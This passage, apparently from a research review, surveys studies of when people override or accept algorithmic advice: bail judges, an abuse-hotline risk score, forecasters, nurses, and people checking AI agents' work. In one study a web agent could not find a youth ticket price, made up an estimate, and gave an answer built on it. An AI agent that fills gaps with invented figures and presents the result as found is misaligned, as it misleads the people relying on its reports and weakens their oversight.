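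People seem to assign this kind of blame equally to those who contradict machines and those who contradict humans. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) compared how people assigned responsibility after someone had received advice from an AI or a human. When the person defied the advice, its source made no difference. When the person followed it, participants assigned slightly more responsibility to the human adviser than to the AI, with average scores of about 37.5 and 35. If the result for defied advice holds more widely, fear of blame would suppress overrides of human and algorithmic advice about equally, so comparing the two kinds of override wouldn't reveal its effect.

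### How trust changes after visible errors

Trust in a source can also change with experience. A monitor who develops algorithm aversion after seeing errors will probably override later recommendations more often, including the good ones.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which errors people see. They showed 577 Americans a generative AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. They had to write its instructions themselves and would earn 50 cents for each success.

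The average bid for a chance to use the tool was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool's success rate had carried over to the new diagrams, that chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants may have bid low because they doubted their own instructions or disliked risk. They responded to the errors, but less strongly than the success rate alone would suggest. Between one error and five, their bids fell by 22 percent, while the value of the chance would have fallen by 44 percent.

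Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to do more damage, because people find those diagrams easy. Earlier studies had found that people judge a system to be less accurate after it makes mistakes on easy tasks. The average bids were 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 cents after hard-task errors, a difference that could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis did find an effect of task difficulty among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI and had seen five errors. Participants also expected AI to be less useful after easy-task errors than after hard-task errors.

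So a blatant failure doesn't necessarily make people much warier than an understandable one does. But the experiment measured whether people would pay to use the tool, and gave them no recommendation to correct.

Kovach and colleagues looked at what people do right after a recommendation that seems obviously wrong to them. They selected cases where a participant was at least 90 percent sure, the AI contradicted them, and they then moved by no more than 5 points, counting only participants who had changed an answer at least once before. These 3,122 cases made up about 5 percent of the total.

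Participants revised their answer on the next face 10.7 percent of the time after one of these cases, compared with 22.0 percent after other cases. Once Kovach and colleagues controlled for differences between participants, the round, the recommendation and the participant's own estimate, this gap fell from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7, which could easily be chance (p = 0.184). The raw gap therefore doesn't establish that participants lost trust in the AI. People who seldom listen to the AI produce more of these cases, because barely changing an answer is part of the definition, and they are also less likely to revise the next answer whatever has just happened.

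One other measure gave slightly stronger evidence. Participants moved an average of 3.6 points towards the AI's next recommendation after an apparent mistake and 7.1 points otherwise. With the same controls, the difference fell to 0.7 points (p = 0.021). Kovach and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and mixed. At most, it shows a small loss of trust on the next face, and the analysis doesn't establish how trust changes over many apparent mistakes.

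### When nobody learns of the error

Participants in that analysis never learned anyone's real age during the task, so the "obvious mistakes" were only recommendations that looked clearly wrong to them. The AI judged 76 percent of the faces correctly, while participants' first answers were correct about 62 percent of the time. Some of the recommendations they dismissed must have been correct. Without feedback, people can judge a source only by how well it agrees with them, so they may lose trust in it when it is right and they are wrong.

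People may also keep trusting a model when its recommendation is badly wrong. A monitor in Zurich who found a recommendation plausible had no reason to trust the model less, even if the recommendation was 40 percentiles off. Participants who watched the diagram tool fail could lower their bids, but the Zurich monitors had no comparable record of failures.

Judges learn about some of their mistakes but not others. If a judge follows a wrong recommendation to jail someone, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved if released. If the judge overrides a recommendation to jail and the defendant commits a crime, the mistake is public. Judges may therefore come to trust recommendations to jail more than they should.

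## The effort of checking and what attention misses

A monitor who neither overtrusts a recommendation nor fears blame may still accept it because checking takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose, often without realising it, between verifying an AI's answer and accepting it unchecked. If so, people should accept fewer wrong answers when verifying is easier or when being right matters more to them.

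### When a check is worth making

A simple version of this cost-benefit account fits in one line. A person checks a recommendation when

chance that it is wrong × chance that checking finds the error × gain from fixing it > cost of checking

Suppose an office uses software to approve expense claims, and a clerk can compare each claim with the receipts. The clerk's time costs 50 cents a minute. A simple claim takes one minute to check, and a complicated one, with receipts in several currencies, takes ten.

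| | Simple claim | Complicated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the software is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that checking finds the error | 80% | 80% |
| Average error | €50 | €100 |
| Expected gain from checking | €2 | €4 |
| Cost of checking | €0.50 | €5 |

Checking a complicated claim is worth twice as much as checking a simple one but takes ten times the effort. A clerk who checks only when the benefit outweighs the effort checks every simple claim and no complicated ones, correcting 80 percent of the smaller errors and none of the larger ones.

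Effort alone can therefore produce a shrinking override, but only because the claims with large errors in this example are also hard to check. If a complicated claim took five minutes to check, the check would cost €2.50, and the clerk would check everything and correct the larger errors by more. Checking becomes rarer as errors grow only if large errors fall mainly on cases where checking costs more or is less likely to find anything, and only if that difference outweighs the larger gain from fixing them.

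The account also requires large errors to be inconspicuous. The clerk decides whether to check before knowing if the claim is wrong, so the size of an error can affect that decision only if something in the claim hints at it, such as a €4,000 taxi fare. A clerk who spots that fare might put the chance of an error at 90 percent. Even with an average error of €100, the expected gain from checking would rise to €72, far above its cost. The account therefore predicts that people will check large errors more when those errors look odd.

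How much a clerk checks depends on what the clerk gains from it. A clerk on a fixed salary bears the tedium while the employer keeps the savings, so the clerk may check much less than the employer would like. But that would discourage checks of every kind of claim.

### Mazes that are easier or harder to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 Americans. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies (83.5 percent). Participants got no feedback during the test itself.

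The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. When people saw only the AI's suggested exit, they accepted more wrong exits in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the route instead of solving the maze. Seeing the route made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, but it made people accept fewer wrong exits in the largest ones.

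A written route ("left, up, right") gave the same information but took more work to follow. People who got it accepted wrong exits about as often as people who got no explanation. In the version that was easiest to check, the highlighted route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

In the fourth study, 114 people solved some large mazes for 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents, and they accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate. In the fifth study, 76 people put a higher financial value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations in general when the maze was harder.

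These studies support the inequality well, because the researchers varied the effort required to check and the reward separately, and behaviour changed as predicted. People who often accepted the AI's recommendations in difficult mazes may have tried to check them and failed, but the effect of the bonus suggests that at least some chose not to check.

The maze experiments can't show whether overrides shrink, because all wrong exits are equally bad. But people missed more errors when checking was harder, which is evidence for part of the condition under which overrides would shrink.

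### A price model that overvalued bathrooms

Errors did vary in size in four experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Their 3,800 participants, all recruited on MTurk, estimated what flats in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. They saw eight facts about each flat, including its floor area, its distance from the subway and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Most also saw a model's prediction. The simplest version of the model used only two of the facts:

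price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model explained 82 percent of the variation in prices, but it did not account for how many bedrooms went with the bathrooms. It valued one real flat with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet at $1.19 million, though the flat had sold for $649,000. The researchers also invented a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model valued at about $1.5 million. Because the invented flat has no true price, it can show only how far people's estimates differed from the model's.

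The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. One group worked without a model. The other four saw a model with two or eight features, and its formula was either shown or hidden. All versions gave the same rounded prediction for every flat except the real one with two bathrooms. Participants practised on ten flats and learned their true prices, then judged twelve more without feedback, with the two unusual flats last. For each flat, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

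On the ten ordinary flats, the model was the most accurate, followed by people who had seen it and then people who had not. Those who had seen it would have done better by accepting its predictions. The order was reversed on the flat with two bathrooms, where people who had never seen the model were the most accurate and the model was the least.

Unaided people came closer to the true price of that flat using the same facts, so the model's error was at least partly visible. People who saw the model's prediction moved away from it, but not far enough. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that they anchored on the prediction.

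One of the ordinary flats had an error just as large. The two-feature model valued a three-bedroom, two-bathroom flat at $1.97 million when the flat had sold for $2.53 million. Nothing unusual about its layout gave people reason to suspect a $560,000 error. The main analyses average the ten ordinary flats together, so they don't show whether people corrected this error less than the more conspicuous one, or how overrides generally varied with error size.

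### Why seeing the formula made corrections smaller

The researchers expected people to follow a simple model more closely on ordinary flats if they could see how it worked, but found no significant difference (p = 0.5). On the flat with three bathrooms, where people most needed to correct the model, seeing the formula made them stay closer to its inflated price (p = 0.003).

For the flat with two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no clear difference to how far people moved from the model's prediction, but it made their final estimates less accurate (p < 0.001). These findings are somewhat hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the true price and the model's price can only become less accurate by moving closer to the model's price.

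A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided all the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people. The effect on the three-bathroom flat appeared again (p < 0.001). For the two-bathroom flat, there was again no clear difference in how far people moved from the model (p = 0.069). These results roughly fit the researchers' prediction that the formula would do more harm the more unusual the flat was. Of the findings in these experiments, this pattern comes closest to showing that people correct larger errors less, but a formula can weaken the larger correction more than the smaller one and still leave it larger.

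Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed information overload as the cause. People shown the formula may have failed to notice that the flat had more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people shown the eight-feature formula, who had the most to read, also made the least accurate estimates for ordinary flats.

But anchoring could have contributed, because participants gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those with the simple formula could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million. Those without it tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout.

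In the third experiment, unlike in the earlier ones, the 999 participants estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they heard about any model. They then saw each flat again with their own estimate and the model's prediction, and could revise their answer. The formula no longer made a clear difference on either unusual flat (p = 0.34 and p = 0.85). Estimating first may have helped people notice the layout, or seeing their own lower number on the screen may have kept them from anchoring on the model's high prediction.

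Another group in this experiment saw the hidden eight-feature model's predictions labeled "Human Expert". They gave the advice about as much weight as people who thought it came from a model did (p = 0.70), which fits the small differences between sources in Zurich.

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, was designed to isolate the effect of overload. Participants didn't have to guess the model's prediction, so no such guess was on the screen to anchor them. Everyone used the two-feature model, and the researchers added a second invented flat, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For both unusual flats, the researchers used a red message to tell half of the participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and ask them to take it into account.

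Without the message, people who could see the formula once again stayed closer to the model's predictions for both flats (p < 0.001), so anchoring on their own guess of the prediction can't be the whole explanation. The message made people move further from the model. With it, seeing the formula had no detectable effect for the flat from the earlier experiments (p = 0.996), and any remaining effect for the smaller flat could have been chance (p = 0.10).

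Overload is consistent with all of this, but besides directing attention, the message implied that the prediction was wrong and called for a response. People might therefore have lowered their estimates even if they had already noticed the bathrooms. The formula may also have persuaded people, since reading that each bathroom adds $350,000 gives them a reason to accept a high price. Recording where people looked could have helped separate these explanations.

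Overload is different from deciding to save effort. Someone who never notices the third bathroom has no reason to check more closely, and paying them more might not help.

### When rejecting an answer means supplying another

Correcting an error can take more work than letting it pass, even after a person has found it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of this extra work by asking 2,784 Americans to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggested figures themselves. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

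Each person checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, which made no clear difference to later answers. Beck and colleagues measured performance on the other seven tables, four with wrong suggestions and three with correct ones.

People who had to supply the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68 percent against 66 percent), but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's characteristics and the time they took. The extra work therefore discouraged good and bad overrides alike, much as a fixed penalty for every override would. The Zurich monitors always had to do this extra work, because they could reject a recommendation only by entering another number.

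The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong table cell, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. Difficulty also led to wrong overrides. For one table, only 21 percent of participants accepted a correct suggestion that they needed to know about two ways of measuring emissions from electricity to recognize as correct.

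Participants spent about as long on tables with wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on tables with right ones (55 seconds), so the errors don't seem to have prompted a closer look. The experiment doesn't show whether the hardest errors were also the largest in tonnes of emissions, as they would have to be for overrides to shrink.

Unlike the bonus in the maze study, Beck and colleagues' bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, but it was also much smaller. A correct maze could earn 50 cents, while the accuracy bonus was 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants, or about 7.5 pence for an average participant over the whole task. A larger bonus might have encouraged participants to read more carefully, but it couldn't have taught them the accounting rules.

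### Checking the work of AI agents

AI agents carry out whole tasks, such as writing a program or comparing prices on several websites, and people often look only at the finished result. To check it, they have to reconstruct steps they didn't watch. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined records of 96 tasks by web agents. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but only 3 contained evidence a person would need to verify the answer.

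The tool HANSEL picks out the pages behind an AI agent's answer and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and search terms. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with the tool and four without it. Four of the eight answers were wrong. When people ended up with the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 seconds without it. They also rated the work as easier with the tool. They got 46 of 56 answers right with it and 42 of 56 without it, so the tool clearly reduced the effort of checking but improved accuracy only a little, if at all.

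*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had made up an estimate for a youth ticket because it couldn't find the price, and only three of those six participants noticed.

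The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of its steps, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two formats, so part of the gap may be due to errors that were easier to spot. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

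For the third study, the researchers combined the list with links to the evidence. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the new design, compared with 271 without it. Overall accuracy barely changed, with 37 of 48 judgments correct with the new design and 35 of 48 without it. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new design, averaging 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7 compared with 3.6. These estimates are rough because the study had so few participants, but they suggest that making answers easier to check can reassure people without helping them catch many more errors.

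A summary can help only with errors it makes visible. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's work as a diagram remembered more of its main steps than people who reviewed it as a chat. The diagram's benefit was clearer for errors that appeared in its structure. In another task, the agent treated a fictional place on a CV as a real location in Europe, and people could know every step it took without noticing the mistake.

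Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traced where checks break down. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that passed those tests. The instructions warned that passing didn't guarantee correct code. The 71 silent defects with usable results ended as follows:

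| Outcome | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Person relied on the automatic tests alone | 6 |
| Person made only general checks | 23 |
| Person looked for a different problem | 5 |
| Person produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Person recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Person fixed the defect | 28 |

People missed or failed to fix 43 defects, but they had done some checking of their own in all but 6 of those cases. Most had done checks that couldn't reveal the problem. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again wouldn't expose this. To find the error, the person had to think of testing refunds, for example by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking that the total was zero.

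People seldom knew that their checks had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The difference doesn't prove that more time would have helped, because repairing a defect also takes time.

By contrast, participants readily identified visible failures, which may also have made them more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. Only six people had that intervening task, so the evidence that caution fades is tentative.

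General distrust of AI doesn't seem to be enough to make people catch its mistakes. In the human part of *CoworkerBench* (2026), people worked through simulated office days, and an AI assistant did most or all of the work on 96 of the 173 days when they had one. Only 2 people said they would trust an AI to do such a day's work unchecked, but only 18 caught a mistake in its work. Some of the others may have had no mistakes to catch.

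### Whether effort could shrink the overrides in Zurich

Effort and limited attention help explain why people miss errors, but they would explain the Zurich result only if the model made its largest errors on the students who were hardest to judge. Sele and Chugunova's published results don't establish that it did. The profiles all took about the same amount of work to read, although those with conflicting facts may have been harder to interpret.

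All the students had little incentive to think hard. Because one answer in 20 counted for the bonus, bringing an answer 5 percentiles closer to the truth was worth at most about 15 Swiss centimes on average. This weak incentive could explain careless work in general.

Skipping checks also doesn't explain the monitors' behavior well. The easiest way to save effort is to leave a recommendation unchanged, but monitors changed more than half of the recommendations with large errors. Their average override fell mainly because the changes they made were smaller. Saving effort can explain this only if monitors made quick, token adjustments to difficult profiles instead of working out an estimate.

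Response times could help test this. If monitors were saving effort on the five students with large errors, they should have answered more quickly for those students than for the other fifteen. If they took just as long, saving effort would be a poor explanation.

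## How professionals respond when a model is badly wrong

In 2016 and 2017, a computer fault gave staff at a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania the wrong risk scores for some families. The staff often decided as if they had seen the right scores, even when the displayed score was furthest off. They were trained workers making real decisions. The monitors in Zurich, who did the opposite, were mostly students.

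### A faulty risk score

The hotline serves Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Its call workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. From August 2016 they used a statistical tool that searched the county's records on everyone connected with a call and produced a score from 1 to 20. The score reflected how likely any of the children were to be removed from home or become the subject of another call. If the removal part of the score was 18 or higher, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

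The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the tool could score a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Most matched or nearly matched, but some were far apart. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the county adopted the tool, excluding those the law required it to investigate.

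Workers investigated 66 percent of the cases labelled mandatory on the screen, but only 57 percent of those where the label was wrong. They therefore overrode 34 percent of mandatory labels overall and 43 percent of the wrong ones, whereas in Zurich the override rate was slightly lower for large errors. These workers scored at least 0.2 on the sensitivity scale, compared with −0.1 for the Zurich monitors. Their true score must be higher, because the 34 percent includes the wrong labels. The workers did better than chance at detecting wrong labels, but they were still far from reliable.

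Workers responded more clearly to scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of cases where it was too low, compared with around 30 percent of cases where it was right or too high.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then took all the cases that should have had the mandatory label and grouped them by the score workers actually saw. Workers investigated about the same share in every group. Even when a family's removal score was more than 12 points too low, workers were as likely to investigate it as a family with the label.

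A flat response is good news in Allegheny County because it was the decision that stayed the same. In Zurich it would have been a failure, because it would have meant that overrides did not grow with the error. Suppose that a family should have a score of 19. If workers investigate such families equally often whether the screen shows 19, 14 or 6, they have in effect corrected the 5-point and 13-point errors in full, so their overrides grow exactly as fast as the errors.

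Workers were much worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top group of scores, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. This may be because workers who doubt a high score investigate anyway, since missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit. Judges may show the opposite pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research in Maryland on sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

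### Why the workers could see the errors

The call workers had information from the caller that the tool lacked. They could also look up the family's history in the county's data system, where it was still correct, and find the facts that the tool had missed. They had learned to make these decisions without a score, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who joined after the tool was introduced would do as well.

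The tool displayed only a number, without an explanation or a list of the facts behind it. Such a list might have exposed the fault, but De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might also have trusted the list and stopped looking at the original records.

Workers could therefore see most of the error that the fault caused, and larger errors were probably easier to notice and correct. The fault could lower a score by 12 points only if the tool missed a lot of history, and all of that history was still in the records for the worker to see.

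De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the shown score with the recalculated one, not with what later happened to the child, so their comparison leaves out the errors that the tool makes when it works properly. If the tool correctly calculates a score of 5 for a child who then comes to serious harm, that doesn't count as an error. The Zurich experiment measured errors of this kind, where the model calculated its prediction correctly but the person's actual outcome was different. The two results therefore contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

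After an investigation, the social worker who visited the family decides whether to offer services, which provides one check on the call workers' decisions that doesn't depend on the model's score. Among investigated families with a shown score between 11 and 15, more than half of those whose score was too low were accepted for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. The call workers had evidently found families that the social workers who met them thought needed help. We can't check the decisions to turn families away in this way, because nobody visited those families.

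The faulty scores were not assigned at random, so the families who got them may have been unusual. Workers investigated 58 percent of high-risk cases before the tool arrived and 71 percent afterwards, which suggests that they paid attention to it. But if the label caused that rise, workers should have investigated families less often when the fault removed the label, and they didn't. Perhaps those families had especially long or alarming records, and workers would have investigated them more often than other high-risk families even without a tool. In that case, the steady investigation rate overstates how completely workers corrected the errors.

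The recalculated scores may also include facts that nobody knew at the time of the call. The county updates its records as a case develops, for instance when a different person becomes the suspected perpetrator, and an investigation can lead to such updates. Some families may therefore have a high recalculated score because a worker chose to investigate them. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that these updates affected the scores less than the fault did.

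### Private information that makes decisions worse

Bail judges also have information that their algorithm doesn't use, and most of them seem to make worse decisions because of it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge got a report with a recommendation and two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The report also contained information that the algorithm didn't use, such as details of the charge, whether the person was homeless, and any concerns noted by a court officer. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

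It is hard to tell whether those overrides were right, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Judges also differ in how much risk they tolerate. A lenient judge may accept the algorithm's assessment that a defendant is risky and release them anyway, so an override doesn't imply that the algorithm was wrong.

To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80 percent of defendants with a rule that releases the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. If the defendants the judge releases miss court or get arrested more often than those the rule would have released, the judge's overrides have made the decisions less accurate.

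Some people in the rule's 80 percent were in jail, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how often they would have committed misconduct if released. The court assigns judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, so all judges see similar defendants. The researchers took everyone below a given risk score and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. At that point nobody is in jail, so the line gives the misconduct rate for the whole group. Many judges already released a high share of these defendants, so the line didn't have to go far beyond the data.

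By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that share is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points.

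The totals show how experienced judges could do worse than random. Of every 1,000 defendants, about 830 were released at some point, and 15.9 percent of those, or 132, committed misconduct. The line gives a rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants, so releasing everyone would have led to 147 cases. The 170 people in jail would have added only 15 of these, a rate of about 9 percent. The judges appear to have jailed people who were less risky than the ones they released. This calculation is rough, and if the 14.7 percent is off by 2 points, the rate for the jailed group could be as low as zero or as high as about 20 percent.

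The 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm weren't just lucky, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges and treated the facts it used in nearly the same way, but they used other information differently. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, although neither fact was strongly related to risk. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge did predict misconduct.

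The weaker judges also overreacted to other people's crimes. Their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points in the four shifts after they heard the case of a defendant arrested for serious violence while on release. The better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

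Misconduct is a yes-or-no outcome, so this study can't measure how wrong a recommendation was or show whether judges caught the worst ones less often. But it weakens the case for relying on private information as a safeguard. The hotline workers could check a fact that the tool had got wrong, but a judge who learns that a defendant has no telephone still has to work out how that affects the risk of misconduct, and most of these judges seem to have guessed badly. Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't apply.

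### Large adjustments and large errors

A statistical sales forecast extends past patterns into the future, so it doesn't account for next month's price cut, which the company's forecaster knows about. This is among the most useful kinds of private information, and forecasters act on it constantly.

For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, the companies' forecasters adjusted 75 percent of their statistical forecasts. At every company except the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error slightly, by 3.6 points. The largest adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while the smallest made little difference and sometimes made forecasts worse. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) reached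 the same conclusion in a fuller analysis.

Fildes and Goodwin think forecasters make large adjustments only when they have solid information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Many of the small adjustments seemed meant to show that the forecasters were still doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early and approve the later ones with little scrutiny.

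This finding need not contradict a shrinking override, because it sorts forecasts by the size of the adjustment, not the size of the error. An adjustment improves a forecast only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the error. If large adjustments helped, many of them must have been made to forecasts with large errors, but this doesn't show how many large errors the forecasters left alone. If 100 forecasts are badly wrong and the forecasters make large, helpful changes to 20 of them, their large adjustments will look excellent even though they ignored the other 80.

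Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016) report in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?* that an older series of company studies by Mathews and Diamantopoulos found forecasters were more likely to adjust the forecasts that would otherwise have had the largest errors. If that is right, the override rate rose with the error, contrary to the Zurich result. These studies are the closest thing in forecasting to a direct test of that result.

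Petropoulos and colleagues also propose grading each adjustment by dividing the override by the error, *a* ÷ *e*, which gives the share of the error that the forecaster removed. A value of 1 removes the whole error, 0.5 removes half, and anything above 2 leaves the forecast worse than before. A negative value means the forecaster adjusted in the wrong direction. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, the statistical forecast is 600 units, the forecaster raises it to 650, and the company sells 580. The override is 50 and the error is −20, so the value is −2.5. Petropoulos and colleagues call anything below −1 or above 3 a "big loss".

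Adjustments in the wrong direction were common. At the three companies other than the retailer, more than a third of the upward adjustments should have been downward. If those companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the average percentage error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of by 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

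The retailer's upward adjustments looked even worse, raising the average error from 32 to 65 percent. But its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which is intentionally a higher number than likely sales. Much of their apparent incompetence came from scoring those estimates against actual sales. The same problem could arise wherever a researcher scores overrides against an outcome that the monitor wasn't trying to predict.

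In an experiment reported in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, Goodwin and Fildes (1999) had people forecast sales that followed a regular pattern with occasional promotions. People changed the statistical forecast when it was highly reliable, and ignored it when it would have been the ideal starting point for an adjustment. More recently, de Baets and Harvey found that people adjusted too little for promotions, according to Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*. Company forecasters, by contrast, were too optimistic when they raised a forecast. This difference could be due to the influence of marketing colleagues, which is absent in an experiment.

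Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal ran two experiments in which forecasters knew the average effect of past promotions and received other information about the coming one. The extra information distracted them from the average. For example, promotions might raise sales by 50 percent on average, but a forecaster who hears that a celebrity will appear in the campaign might enter 80 percent. Nobody knows how much the celebrity will add to sales, and some of the past campaigns may have had celebrities too. The missing telephone number misled judges in much the same way. Both times, people had information about the specific case that was not in the algorithm, and they had no good way of knowing how much it should change the prediction.

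### Following a prediction against the evidence

Even people with relevant training don't always correct visible errors. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the experimental condition, they might also see an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes pointing out relevant data, or both.

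The researchers compared predictions of different quality and described the results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading.

Performance here means how well people distinguished emergencies from other patients. Suppose unaided nurses rate their concern 3 points higher on average for emergencies than for other patients. Nurses who did 100 percent worse would give both groups the same average rating, and nurses who did 120 percent worse would be slightly more concerned about the patients who were fine.

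These results show that the worst predictions did the most damage, but not that people overrode them less. Imagine a nurse who would rate an emergency patient 8 and who always goes halfway to the AI. To keep the sums simple, put the AI's prediction on the same scale:

| | Mildly wrong AI | Badly wrong AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's rating | 6 | 2 |
| Nurse's final rating | 7 | 5 |
| Override | 1 | 3 |
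| Harm compared with no AI | 1 | 3 |

If people give the AI's recommendation a fixed weight, tripling its error triples both the size of their override and the harm. Performance would therefore collapse at the worst predictions even if people's overrides did not shrink. To tell whether overrides shrank, the researchers would have to report how far people's ratings were from the AI's at each level of error.

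The experiment does establish that a visible error can go uncorrected. The algorithm struggled with some routine cases that unaided nurses handled easily with the same patient data. When the screen showed a misleading prediction, people got such cases wrong. The notes didn't help much, even when they pointed to data that contradicted the prediction. According to Ohio State University, the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away".

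The researchers believe the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, because participants couldn't reliably tell when it was wrong. They don't think participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI. Their explanation is plausible, but students in a course exercise may also have assumed that a hospital's system was more reliable than their own judgment. The experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, so it offers little evidence about people who do this work every day.

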